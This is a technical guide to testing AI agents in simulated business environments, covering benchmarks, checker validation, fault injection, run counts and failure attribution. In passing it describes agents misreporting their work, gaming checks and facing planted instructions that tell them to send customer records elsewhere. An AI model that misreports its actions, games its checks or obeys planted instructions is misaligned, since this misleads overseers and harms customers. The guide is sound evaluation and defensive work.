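Many of today's environments follow the pattern of tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2024. A language model plays a customer, the agent responds using tools and a small database, and a written policy limits what the agent may do. The checker looks at the final state of the database. Malay and colleagues count 165 tasks in tau-bench across two domains, with 28 tools and three tables. That is enough to test whether an agent gives in to a customer who wants a forbidden refund, but the agent has little to search,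 and each task stays within one application. Later versions add a telecom domain, where the customer also has to take actions, and a banking domain with a large, disorganised knowledge base. Researchers have also replaced the simulated customer with real people.

EnterpriseOps-Gym has far more records and tools, and 1,150 tasks across eight areas of work. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of them. In the *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, an independent rerun by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, Claude Fable 5 came first with 51.1%, and two versions of Gemini Flash scored within about a point of it. Both sets of results come from an easier setting in which the agent receives only the tools it needs for the task. The agent also has no customer to question. Models did worst in March on IT service management, where the best model reached 28.5%,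 and on tasks that combine several areas.

AutomationBench also tests whether an agent can find the right tools, by giving it a search function and about 500 calls to search through. Shepard and Salimans of Zapier, which connects business applications, based the tasks on workflows that the company's customers had found difficult to set up. They deliberately made easy tasks harder with irrelevant data, misleading names and overriding rules until current models struggled. The best score in April 2026 was 9.9%, but even a small model solved 97% of a separate set of simple tasks, so the low score doesn't mean that agents fail at 90% of office work.

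The low figure is also partly due to scoring, which gives an agent nothing for a partly completed task. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a version with 657 tasks and 40 applications that counts the share of objectives an agent completes without breaking a rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored about 38% on this version, against 9.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original. The tasks differ somewhat, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. Partial credit can help developers locate a failure, but all-or-nothing scoring is closer to what a customer experiences when only two of three invoices are correct.

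ITBench, from IBM, covers the work of engineers who keep computer systems running. Malay and colleagues count 94 tasks in three domains. The best-known part of ITBench covers incidents in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. In the version that Artificial Analysis uses, the agent receives a frozen snapshot of an incident, with its alerts, events, records of requests and a map of which component depends on which, and must name the components responsible. Esakkiraja and colleagues use 40 such scenarios. A snapshot needs no resetting because the agent can't change it, but this also means the agent can't restart a component to see whether the fault goes away, or make the outage worse. Leading models scored below 50% when Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) appeared in May.

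Mehta and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, designed CoreCraft for depth rather than breadth. It simulates one seller of computer parts, with more than 2,500 linked records (customers, orders, warranties, stock levels) but only 23 tools. It deliberately includes conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and searches that cut off their results without warning. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all November orders for a product. The search tool returned its maximum of ten, going back only to 18 November, and the model reported them as the complete list. In a simulation with only eight such orders, the same behaviour would have produced the right answer. The best model passed 30.8% of the tasks.

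Mehta and colleagues also used CoreCraft for training. After one pass through 1,000 tasks, the model GLM 4.6 improved from 25.37% to 36.76% on 150 held-out tasks. It also gained 7.4 percentage points on the retail part of a later version of tau-bench, 6.8 on a set of long tasks involving many applications and 4.5 on a function-calling test, so it evidently learned something that isn't specific to one shop. The authors say this is consistent with the benefits of a realistic environment, but to show that realism was the cause, they would need to train a second model on a tidier copy of the same company. The three gains outside CoreCraft were also measured on benchmarks rather than at a real workplace.

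In training, their checker was a language model that graded the agent's final response against a list written by experts. That works well for questions about stock or compatibility, but grading a refund also requires checking whether the money was returned.

| Environment | Size | Best score | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 165 tasks, 28 tools | Later versions have replaced it | Work across applications |
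| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 1,150 tasks, 512 tools | 51.1% | Finding the tools, talking to a customer |
| AutomationBench | 600 public tasks and at least as many private ones, 47 applications | 9.9% in April 2026 | Access rights, talking to a customer |
| ITBench | 94 tasks, 40 of them incident diagnoses in one common version | Below 50% in May 2026 | Repairing the system |
| CoreCraft | 1,150 tasks for training and testing, 23 tools | 30.8% | In training, a direct check of the final records |
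| World of Workflows | 234 tasks, 55 workflows | Up to seven times higher with the log | Work outside IT and its records |

None of these environments has all seven parts in full. A company that builds its own can borrow the customer from tau-bench, the untidy records from CoreCraft and the background workflows from World of Workflows. It will probably have to design the movable clock itself.

### Validating a case before use

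A faulty test case does more harm when developers are collecting failures than when they are ranking models. An impossible task hardly changes a ranking, because every model fails it. Developers collecting failures will see the agent fail the task in every run, take this for their most consistent finding and write a control for it.

Banerjee and colleagues write the all-or-nothing rule for passing a case as a product. In slightly simplified notation, each check $c$ in the set $D$ gives 1 or 0 for a run $\tau$ with final state $x_T$:

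$$Y(\tau)=\prod_{c\in D}c(\tau,x_T)$$

Validation means running solutions whose correct verdict is already known. The reference solution and every valid alternative must give $Y=1$, and every deliberately wrong solution must give $Y=0$.

*CrossEnv* describes a two-stage test of the reference solution. Its builders first reset all the applications, replay the recorded actions and require the same successful result. Then they have agents attempt the task independently. The second stage matters because the builders derive the checker from the first run of the reference solution. If that solution contained a mistake, such as the wrong label on an article, the checker would contain it too, and the replay would still pass.

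To test whether a task is solvable, Shepard and Salimans give the agent a hint sheet. It lists the calls the agent has to make and gives clues about the values to fill in, but not the values themselves. With the hints, even small models scored around 80 to 100%. If a strong model still fails a task repeatedly with the hints, a person should read the task before attributing the failures to the agent.

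Malay and colleagues had experts carry out a solution to every task by hand, which is stronger evidence that a solution exists. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the experts' step-by-step plans, it completed only 55.7% of the customer-service tasks and 33.3% of the IT service management tasks. Some of the failures are probably mistakes in carrying out the plan, and others could come from checks that are too strict. Telling them apart would require reading the traces.

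Wrong solutions are cheap to write and find a different kind of fault. The Windows Server case illustrates this. The complete case may have more checks than the label and email queries described earlier. Assuming that each query expects exactly one row, and that the software allows a second link to the same article, the two queries would give these verdicts:

| Run | Correct verdict | Verdict of the two queries |
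|---|---|---|
| Attaches the article as "suggested" and emails the customer | Pass | Pass |
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Attaches it as "resolution" and emails the customer | Fail | Fail |
| Attaches it under both labels and emails the customer | Fail | Pass |
| Does everything correctly, then emails a second company too | Fail | Pass |
| Attaches it correctly and finds the address by another route | Pass | Pass |

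Both wrong passes occurred because the queries check for things that should be there but not for things that shouldn't. Shepard and Salimans add negative checks so that an agent can't succeed by emailing everyone in the company. Arora and colleagues compare the number of records before and after the run, which catches additions that nobody thought to forbid.

Most negative checks are already true before the agent starts. An agent that does nothing satisfies "No email went to another company" and would earn points under partial credit. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which reports AutomationBench results for a new model, therefore uses scoring that removes credit for conditions of this kind. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar gap on tasks with explicit prohibitions, where agents respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%.

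Checks on records and checks on the agent's replies catch different failures. In one CRM-Agent-Bench run, the agent replied correctly and called the right tools in the right order, but it put the same $15.50 purchase through twice. Only the check on the final state failed, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. For four systems, grading the reply alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. If only the records are checked, an agent could process a return correctly, tell the customer the wrong deadline and still pass. Arora and colleagues report that, under such a checker, agents misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the runs that earned a reward. They don't publish the data behind this figure, so it is best read as a warning that the problem can be common.

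Valid alternative solutions are the hardest to test, because the person who wrote the reference solution tends to think of only one way to do the task. Malay and colleagues reduce the problem by designing each task to have a single correct final state, which the agent may reach by any route. This excludes much real work, such as cases where two different articles might both solve the customer's problem. AutomationBench relies on exact text matches and structural checks, so a correct note in unexpected wording can fail unless the request specifies the wording. Requirements about the order of steps, which 164 of the 555 tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench have, can also cause correct work to fail. Some are justified, such as verifying identity before resetting a password, but others, such as looking up the order before the customer, may only reflect what the task's author happened to do first. A good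 test is to give the request and the policy to a colleague who hasn't seen the reference solution, and to run the checker on what the colleague does.

Some test cases need a near-copy with one fact changed to show whether an agent is using judgement. EnterpriseOps-Gym has 30 tasks that an agent can't complete because a tool is missing, a policy forbids the request or a resource isn't available. The agent should decline and change nothing, but an agent that never did anything would also leave the records untouched. The highest score on these tasks was 53.9%, from a low-effort setting of GPT-5.2 that completed only 21.9% of all tasks. In a comparable *AutoGym* case, the agent inspects a cloud account for policy violations and there are none, so an agent that always answers "no violations" would be right. Builders can expose both kinds of agent by pairing each case with a near-copy in which,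 for example, the employee is active instead of inactive, or one resource does break the policy. An agent gets credit for judgement only if it handles both versions correctly.

Shepard and Salimans also trained models against their own checks. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so it exposed several common ways of cheating, and they strengthened the checks in response. A company that can't train models can instead run an agent in the same contained environment, tell it to pass the checks by any method, and review what it tries.

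Adding a tool or a record can break a case that was previously valid. *Occamy-1.0* describes a program that guards against unnoticed changes. Before every run, it compares a digital fingerprint of the benchmark's files with the approved one and blocks the run if they differ. It also repeats runs that crash or come back empty instead of counting them as failures. When builders change something on purpose, they can automatically rerun all the reference, wrong and alternative solutions, and any verdict that has flipped indicates a case that needs repair.

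## Choosing cases and running the agent so that failures appear

Once the cases are valid, developers have to decide which to run and how many times. The choice depends on whether they want to know how often the agent fails or in what ways it fails.

### Ordinary cases and hard cases

To estimate a failure rate, developers need a mix of cases that matches ordinary work. For a service desk, they could pick 200 of last quarter's tickets at random and write a simulated case for each, including the dull ones and the ones customers abandoned. To find failures, they would do better to write cases that are likely to go wrong.

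Suppose 5% of tickets are difficult, and the agent fails on 40% of those and on 2% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.05\times0.40+0.95\times0.02=0.039 .$$

A random sample of 200 tickets would produce about eight failures, only four of them on difficult tickets. Using 200 difficult tickets instead would produce about 80 failures, but the failure rate would be ten times the overall rate.

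In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off using published results from ten benchmarks. They tried several ways of choosing 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. One was to take the tasks that a language model rated most difficult. The typical agent failed on 53 of those, compared with about 27 of 100 random tasks. However, estimates of the agents' success rate were off by 25.8 percentage points when based on the difficult tasks, and by 3.3 when based on the random ones. Across the ten benchmarks, all six methods that looked for difficult tasks gave significantly less accurate estimates than random selection.

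The best method for estimating the rate was to group tasks by visible features, such as type and length, and take one from each group in turn. For one agent, this cut the cost of a test from $225 to $47, with an error of 0.8 points. But on a set of programming-contest problems, its typical error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for choosing tasks at random. This may be because taking tasks equally from every group gives rare kinds too much weight. A company that knows its mix of tickets can draw from each group in proportion to its share of that mix.

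Developers therefore need two sets and should report their results separately. Reweighting can partly correct the distortion in the hard set, but only if developers know how common each kind of case is in live work. A hard set made up of past failures may also include cases the agent failed by chance. If an agent passes a case 70% of the time and fails it today, it will probably pass tomorrow without any repair.

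### Ways of provoking failures

Developers can also take an ordinary case and make one thing go wrong, a method engineers call fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the method to agents and traces this kind of deliberate disruption to Netflix, whose engineers caused failures in their own production systems.

Each provoked failure needs an acceptance criterion written before the run, because almost any behaviour can seem reasonable to someone reading the trace afterwards. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends writing down which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. Each task in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of simulated business workflows, specifies the policy constraints, the expected record changes, the forbidden side effects and what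 the agent has to discuss with the user. The illustrative criteria below follow the same approach.

| Condition | Example on a service desk | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | "Reset Maria's password", with two Marias in the records | The agent asks which Maria before it changes anything |
| Conflicting records | One system lists an employee as active, another as dismissed | It follows the system that the policy ranks higher, or hands the case to a person |
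| Missing permission | The software refuses access to a file | It requests approval or explains the limit, and tries no other account |
| Tool error or timeout | The software saves an update, but the confirmation never arrives | The records contain one update, and the agent confirms this before telling the customer |
| Policy change midway | The refund limit falls while a request is open | It applies the limit that the policy sets for open requests |
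| Impatient or mistaken user | A customer insists on a forbidden refund or gives the wrong order number | It refuses the refund, or corrects the number before acting |
| Planted instruction | A document tells the agent to send customer records elsewhere | It finishes the original task and sends nothing |

Some of these conditions need a decision from the company first. Many policies don't specify which version applies to a request that was already open when the rule changed, and the case has no correct result until the company decides. Developers also need to check that the new policy can reach the agent. If the harness loads the policy only at the start, the agent won't receive the change and can't follow it.

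For planted instructions, the forbidden action should be harmless and easy to detect, such as an email to an invented address inside the simulation. To pass, the agent must also complete the original task, so that it can't pass by doing nothing.

A language model playing a mistaken customer needs a specific false belief and a rule for when to give it up. Otherwise, it may drop the mistake the first time the agent asks a question. InfoQ's *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing*, an interview with Zhou Yu, recommends varying the customers' personalities and goals as well as the unusual situations. How closely these customers resemble real ones is a separate problem.

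### Tool errors and lost replies

When a confirmation gets lost, an agent may repeat the action by retrying, or assume success and hide the fact that the action never happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed 96 stored model responses through different versions of a harness, interrupting the runs at chosen points and using a separate record to check what had changed. In 200 pairs of a crash and a repeated request, each of the simpler versions repeated the action 117 times, and the full version never did.

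Another version prevented duplicates but could not check the records after a crash. In all 100 known crashes that came just after an action, the harness could not establish whether the action had happened. This version would pass a test that checks only for duplicates, so the test must also require the agent to find out whether the action happened. Xu's study is a preprint that used one small test system, so it's better evidence of how these failures arise than of how common they are.

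Faults should also occur in a realistic mix. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and delays, blocks or alters the replies. To decide on the mix, they classified 57,240 discussions from public software projects that provide tools for agents. About 71% of the mix was plain error messages, and the rest included wrong values, delays and calls that never returned.

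Under these faults, the agents' average score for completing tasks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of two open models did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one. Both are much weaker than today's strongest models, so the drop may be a different size for current agents. Also, 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent once they started. People tend to report problems that persist, so Iannillo and colleagues describe the mix as a stress test. Some of the drop was probably unavoidable, since an agent can't finish a task if the only suitable tool stays broken. In such cases, the test should require the agent to report honestly that the task is unfinished.

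The number of faults in a run also depends on its length. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a test that introduces a fault at each tool step with probability $\lambda$. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one fault in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-\lambda)^n .$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the chance of at least one fault is 10% for a single step but 61% for nine, so results on longer tasks look worse partly because more faults occur. The same study separately tests plausible but wrong replies, which are harder to detect because the software reports no error.

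### How ProbeAgent searches for failures

Developers can provoke only the failures they think of. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, describe a program that looks for others and tests its own explanations of them. It works with probes, each consisting of four parts:

$$s=(E,x,g,\pi^*)$$

$E$ is the environment, $x$ the instruction, $g$ the checker and $\pi^*$ a reference solution. The program first tests each probe with the reference solution and with a run that does nothing. A separate language model then reads the instruction and the checker to look for faults. Over 1,451 rounds of building, the first test rejected 349 probes and the model rejected another 638. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that allowed a pass without the intended work.

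The search began with 14 tasks from ten benchmarks. A task qualified only if the agent under test failed it on the first try. A language model builds a new probe from such a task, changing the setting but keeping the question and required outcome. The agent attempts the probe three times. When it fails, a model reads the trace and proposes an explanation covering the wrong or missing action, where it occurred, what triggered it and how to correct it.

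ProbeAgent then tests the explanation on sibling environments, which keep the triggering condition but change details such as the subject, the data or the file format. In Huang and colleagues' example, an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet file but stops without saving the required report. In a sibling environment, the agent must query a database and save the result in another format. If it gets the result but again stops without saving it, this supports the explanation. A failed attempt to save the file would be a different error.

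When the program observes a new kind of failure, it queues three siblings. If there are at least three siblings, it labels an error "agent behaviour" if it recurs in two thirds or more of them, "task-specific" if it recurs in none, and "weak" otherwise. After building three siblings in a row, the program has to return to exploring, and it picks the task category with the fewest probes so far. It abandons a probe that isn't ready after five rounds or 30 minutes.

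Huang and colleagues ran the search on 22 combinations of model and harness and collected 1,244 explained failures. In their study of recurrence, 119 of 239 explanations reached sibling testing within the budget, and 94 of those had enough siblings for a verdict. Recurrence met the "agent behaviour" criterion for 20 of the 94 and was weak for 26. For the other 48, the error recurred in no sibling. About half of the 94 explanations thus had no support outside their original task, and controls based on them might have prevented nothing.

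The labels are uncertain because an error counts as recurring in a sibling if it appears in any run there. Suppose an error occurs independently in 10% of runs, and the program makes three runs in each of three siblings. The error has a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) of never appearing in those runs and so being labelled "task-specific". An error that occurs in 30% of runs has about a 73% chance of being labelled "agent behaviour", even though the agent usually avoids it.

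For 16 of the combinations, 936 runs used 365 million input tokens, or about 390,000 per run, not counting the work of building and reviewing probes. This average is a poor basis for a budget because usage can vary widely. For Claude Sonnet 5 in one harness, Huang and colleagues report 19.8 million input tokens per run during the search and 112,000 in a later replay. Some faulty probes also remained, and a manual check of 20 environments found six with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

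The number of failures a search finds isn't a failure rate either. ProbeAgent grouped the failures it found by cause, which gave 35 groups for the model GLM-5 but only six for its successor, GLM-5.2. When both models ran the same tasks, the difference in their failure rates could easily have been chance ($p=0.45$), although 18 runs per model were too few to rule out a real difference.

### How many runs are enough

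*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which examines ten runs on each of 500 tasks, criticises published results for relying too often on a single run. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model was run five times on each of 32 combinations of task and simulated user. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, which a single run could not have revealed.

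If an agent passes a case with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, it passes $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$. For $p=0.9$ and $k=8$,

$$0.9^8\approx0.43 .$$

A desk that received eight such requests a day would get through fewer than half its days without a failure. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, advise computing the chance of eight passes in a row for each case before averaging. An agent that always passes half its cases and passes the other half 80% of the time also averages 0.9, but its average chance of passing the same case eight times in a row is $(1+0.8^8)/2$, or 0.58.

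Extra runs can't replace extra cases. With $M$ cases and $N$ runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average pass rate as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{q}{NM} .$$

Here $\tau^2$ measures how much the true pass rate differs between cases, and $q$ measures the average variation between runs of the same case. More runs of each case shrink only the second term. In a numerical example with 20 cases run 20 times each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate cases gave a misleading 2.5 points. Running many ordinary cases a few times each is therefore a better way to estimate a rate.

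Hard cases are worth running more times, because occasional failures are easy to miss. A failure that occurs in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tests a compromise for single prompts, running each one five times and then using the results to predict which prompts would reveal hidden failures if run more.

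### What zero failures can show

If an agent fails with probability $p$, it gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n} .$$

After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 500 failures in 50,000 live cases. Lowering that limit to 50 failures would take about 3,000 clean runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that even 2,000 runs per model typically produce none of the rare failures it studies, which is not enough to establish their rate.

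Medical researchers use the same approximation for side effects that a drug trial didn't find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial checked for such effects, and the same question applies to a checker. If the checker doesn't examine outgoing email, 300 clean runs are no evidence that the agent never emailed the wrong customer. The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that their cases come from the same mix as live work, so it doesn't apply to thirty cases run ten times each.

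### What to save from each run

Developers may want to reread a trace months later, after the model, the policy and the checker have all changed, so each trace needs to include more than the conversation.

| What to save | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, harness, tools, policy, simulation and checker | Finding out what changed between two runs |
| Seeds, the numbers that fix random choices, for the records, faults and simulated user | Recreating the conditions |
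| The full state before and after, with every change in between | Scoring old runs with a corrected checker |
| Every tool call, with its inputs, unedited reply and time | Finding the step where the run went wrong |
| The text the model had in view at each step | Telling whether the agent ignored a fact or never received it |
| Messages to and from the simulated user, and that user's private goal | Checking whether the user behaved as intended |
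| Faults that developers scheduled and faults that occurred | Excluding runs in which the planned fault never happened |
| The reason the run ended, its token use and the result of each check | Separating crashes from completed attempts |

A provider can update a model without changing its name, so the name may not identify the version. Xu warns that the names in his records don't prove which revision produced the responses. With seeds, Iannillo and colleagues could fix the random choices behind their faults, but they couldn't reproduce whole runs exactly. Developers should therefore save the model's replies rather than rely on a rerun to reproduce them.

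The record of faults matters because a planned fault may never occur. In 55 of Iannillo and colleagues' 450 runs with fault injection, no fault reached the agent. Excluding those runs increased the measured drop in the task score from 60% to 67%. Xu didn't record in his first set of runs whether a reply had been lost or only delayed, so he had to run another set.

According to *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), an agent stuck in a loop leaves at least three identical calls in its trace, while altered content in a tool's reply shows up as a difference from a clean run. Because some faults are visible only through such a comparison, developers should keep a trace of the same case without the fault.

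*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a run's ending, text and usage counters to exclude failures of the test setup, such as exhausted credit or a crashed environment. It also treats the absence of tool calls as a sign of such a failure. But Iannillo and colleagues found 17 runs in which the agent called no tool and still gave a plausible answer. On a service desk, such an agent could tell a customer that it had reset a password when it had not. A person should therefore read these runs before anyone discards them.

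## Deciding what failed and sorting failures into classes

The saved trace of a failed run often contains no sign that anything went wrong. An ordinary program usually throws an exception where it fails, but an agent can fail silently, as Huo and colleagues point out. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, also reports that faulty runs often finish without an error message. Developers therefore need a reliable way to tell whether each run failed before they look for causes.

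### Three kinds of checker

A checker can examine the final records, the steps the agent took or the text of the run. Suppose an agent has to confirm a caller's identity, reset a password and explain what to do next.

A check on the final state queries the database after the run and finds the new password. It accepts any route to that result, which is useful when several are acceptable. But it also passes an agent that reset the password and only then confirmed the caller's identity, because the records end up the same. It would also miss an agent that opened the caller's salary file along the way, since reading a file usually changes nothing.

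A path check examines the tool calls, so it can catch both faults. It can miss wrong results, as in the CRM-Agent-Bench run where the agent called the right tools in the right order but still charged for a purchase twice. It can also reject good work. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes a task in which an agent has to copy two lines from a long text file. The benchmark grades only outcomes, so the agent can either use the file-reading tool or write a short program. A path check written around the file-reading tool would fail an agent that wrote a program. Path checks are therefore best limited to steps that the policy requires or forbids.

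A language-model judge can assess what is hard to check with code, such as whether the explanation to the caller was accurate. If it sees only the agent's reply, it may accept a false claim. It can also reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. In ITBench, the agent names the component that caused an outage, but one service can appear in Kubernetes as several objects with different names. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes a judge that receives a list of equivalent names, so an agent gets credit for naming the "load-generator" service even if the reference answer names one of the service's running copies.

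### Measuring a judge against people

Before relying on a judge, developers need people to label a sample of the same traces. The share of matching verdicts is a poor measure when violations are rare. Suppose people find violations in 20 of 200 traces. A judge flags 12 of those 20 and wrongly flags 6 others. It agrees with the people on 93% of traces but misses 40% of the violations. Its total of 18 is also close to the people's 20, because the false alarms partly offset the misses.

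Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. In the example, $p_e$ is about 0.83 and $\kappa$ is about 0.59. A $\kappa$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Developers should still report misses and false alarms separately, because missing a data leak is worse than rereading a harmless trace.

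Human labels also contain errors. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people independently labeled 536 failed runs of web tasks. Their agreement on the main type of failure was 0.62, measured by a version of kappa for several annotators. A fourth person then reviewed the evidence and could overrule the others, which is better than a majority vote when two people have overlooked the same line in a trace.

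Judges can also disagree with one another. *MAESTRO* gave three further judge models the same final responses and correct answers, and found that they could attribute the same failure differently. A company that changes its judge should therefore rescore its old traces before comparing failure rates.

### Unfinished work and forbidden actions

A run can complete its task and still break a rule. *Self-Harness* describes a task in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications, in which the agent had to request money from people who hadn't yet paid their share. The model MiniMax M2.5 sent requests to all seven participants, although four had already paid. These included the three necessary requests, so a checker that looked only for those would have passed the run. If the agent had stopped after two correct requests, it would have left the task unfinished but sent nobody a false demand.

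A single pass or fail can't separate these runs, so each one needs two verdicts, one for the goal and one for the rules:

| | No rule broken | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Goal met | Requests to the three who owe money | Requests to all seven |
| Goal not met | Requests to two of the three, then stops | Requests only to people who have paid |

When an agent leaves work unfinished, a colleague usually loses some time, but a forbidden action may be impossible to undo. If developers count the two together, a change that helps the agent finish more tasks can look like an improvement even if the agent also breaks more rules.

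### Finding the first wrong step

The visible error often comes late. An agent may email the wrong customer at step 9 because it opened the wrong Maria's record at step 3. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would rescue the run. In simplified notation, $Z=1$ marks a failed run, and $\tilde\tau^{(i)}$ is the run that follows if someone corrects step $i$ and lets the agent continue:

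$$i^*=\min\{\,i: Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)})=0\,\}$$

Correcting the address at step 9 might also make the run succeed, but step 3 comes first. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example with a similar chain of dependencies. An agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 outputs the resulting count. DeFA, a program that traces such dependencies, attributes the failure to step 16, as the human annotators did. It checks whether a correct alternative was available at a step and whether that alternative would have changed the outcome.

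Finding the step where an agent went wrong is difficult for both people and programs. All three of Luan and colleagues' annotators chose the same step in 73.88% of failures, and at least two agreed in 95.90%. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls such labels costly and often ambiguous, because choosing a step may require substantial domain knowledge. Huo and colleagues report that even leading models did badly on Who&When, a benchmark for this task, whether they read the whole trace at once, went step by step or repeatedly halved the trace.

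Published accuracy figures can also mislead a company that runs a single agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes between naming the right step and naming the right agent. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps. With only one agent, agent accuracy is always 100%, so only step accuracy matters.

Developers can test whether a suspected step caused a failure by correcting it and running the case again, but a successful rerun proves little because the failure might have disappeared without the correction. When Luan and colleagues reran failed tasks unchanged, the same failure recurred only 67.97% of the time, even with the model's temperature set to zero to make its output as repeatable as possible. They then built a system that feeds the recorded replies back to the agents up to a chosen step and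 lets them continue live from there. With this system, the same failure recurred 80.78% of the time.

A simulated enterprise suits this method well because its software, unlike a log, can respond when the agent does something new. About a fifth of the replays didn't reproduce the failure even without a correction, so developers should rerun the agent several times from the same step, both with and without the correction, and compare the results.

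In Luan and colleagues' tests, rerunning whole tasks repaired at most 6.90% of failures in three attempts, even when the agents received feedback. Intervening at one suspicious step repaired 20.15% in a single attempt. Most failures still remained unrepaired, so either the annotators had often picked the wrong step or the correction was too weak.

### Six possible origins

The first wrong step shows where a run went wrong, but developers also need to know which part of the system to change. These examples are illustrative:

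| Origin | What happened | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent had the policy and the search result in view and still chose the wrong label | Repeat the step several times with the same text in view |
| Harness | The harness removed the policy from the context before the agent chose the label | Restore the text and continue from that step |
| Tool | A search tool ignored the date filter and returned old orders | Make the same call by hand and compare the reply with the records |
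| Policy | Two documents gave different refund limits | Ask the policy's owner which limit applies |
| Simulation | The builder forgot to create the customer's contact record | Run the reference solution and compare with the real software |
| Checker | The agent wrote a correct note, but the checker required different wording | Have a person read the final records without seeing the verdict |

It makes sense to test the checker and the simulation first, because if either is faulty, the run provides little evidence about the agent. Developers can then test the policy, the tools and the harness. They should blame the model only after ruling out the rest, since a model given the wrong facts will usually seem to have made an error of judgement.

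More than one change may fix the same failed run. A stronger model might have chosen the right label, and so might the same model with a control that rejects the wrong one. The failure originates in the model in both cases, but adding the control may be easier. Developers should record the origin and the proposed repair separately. Otherwise, they will eventually count every failure that a control could prevent as a harness fault, and they won't know what to expect from a new model.

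### When a simulation bug counts as an agent failure

Suppose a mock ticket system loses the resolution note whenever an agent writes the note and closes the ticket in the same call. Of 400 cases, 20 involve such a call, and all 20 fail. Another 40 cases expose a real weakness in the agent, but it fails only eight of them. The mock system's bug is therefore the largest failure class.

A developer might respond with a control that writes the note again after the ticket closes. The pass rate rises by five percentage points, and held-out cases show the same gain because they run on the same faulty mock. The real ticket system saves the note the first time, so every ticket ends up with two notes, and some customers may get two emails. Making the same call on a test account of the real software would reveal the mistake; adding simulated cases wouldn't. If the real system loses the note too, the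 fault is in the tool and the control is justified.

*Self-Harness* guarded against a similar error. It kept local copies of some slow-to-download files so that network delays wouldn't count as agent failures, and it excluded tasks that depended on unreliable websites.

### MAST and the ITBench traces

Developers don't have to invent all their failure classes. The most widely reused list is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and Pan (2025) published with colleagues, mainly at the University of California, Berkeley. Six experts developed it from 150 traces. In three rounds on 15 traces, annotators discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions until kappa reached 0.88. That shows people can learn to apply the definitions consistently, though newcomers who missed those discussions might agree less. The result was 14 failure modes in three categories:

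| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task, disobeying the assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly |

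A language model then labelled 1,642 traces. Compared with human labels, its accuracy was 0.94 and its kappa was 0.77. Removing the worked examples from its prompt lowered accuracy only to 0.89, but kappa to 0.58. Both pairs imply that about 74% agreement would occur by chance, probably because most modes are absent from most traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applied MAST to its own failed runs, reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main label. It also warns that several modes can occur only when agents communicate, so failure profiles from systems with different amounts of communication aren't directly comparable.

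MAST describes symptoms, and one symptom can have several origins, as Cemri and Pan show. An agent may repeat a step because the model has lost track of its progress, or because a tool returns the same unhelpful error each time. MAST also has no failure mode for harm. Sending payment requests to people who had already paid would fall in the same class, "disobeying the task", as using the wrong date format, so a company needs to add its own classes for forbidden actions.

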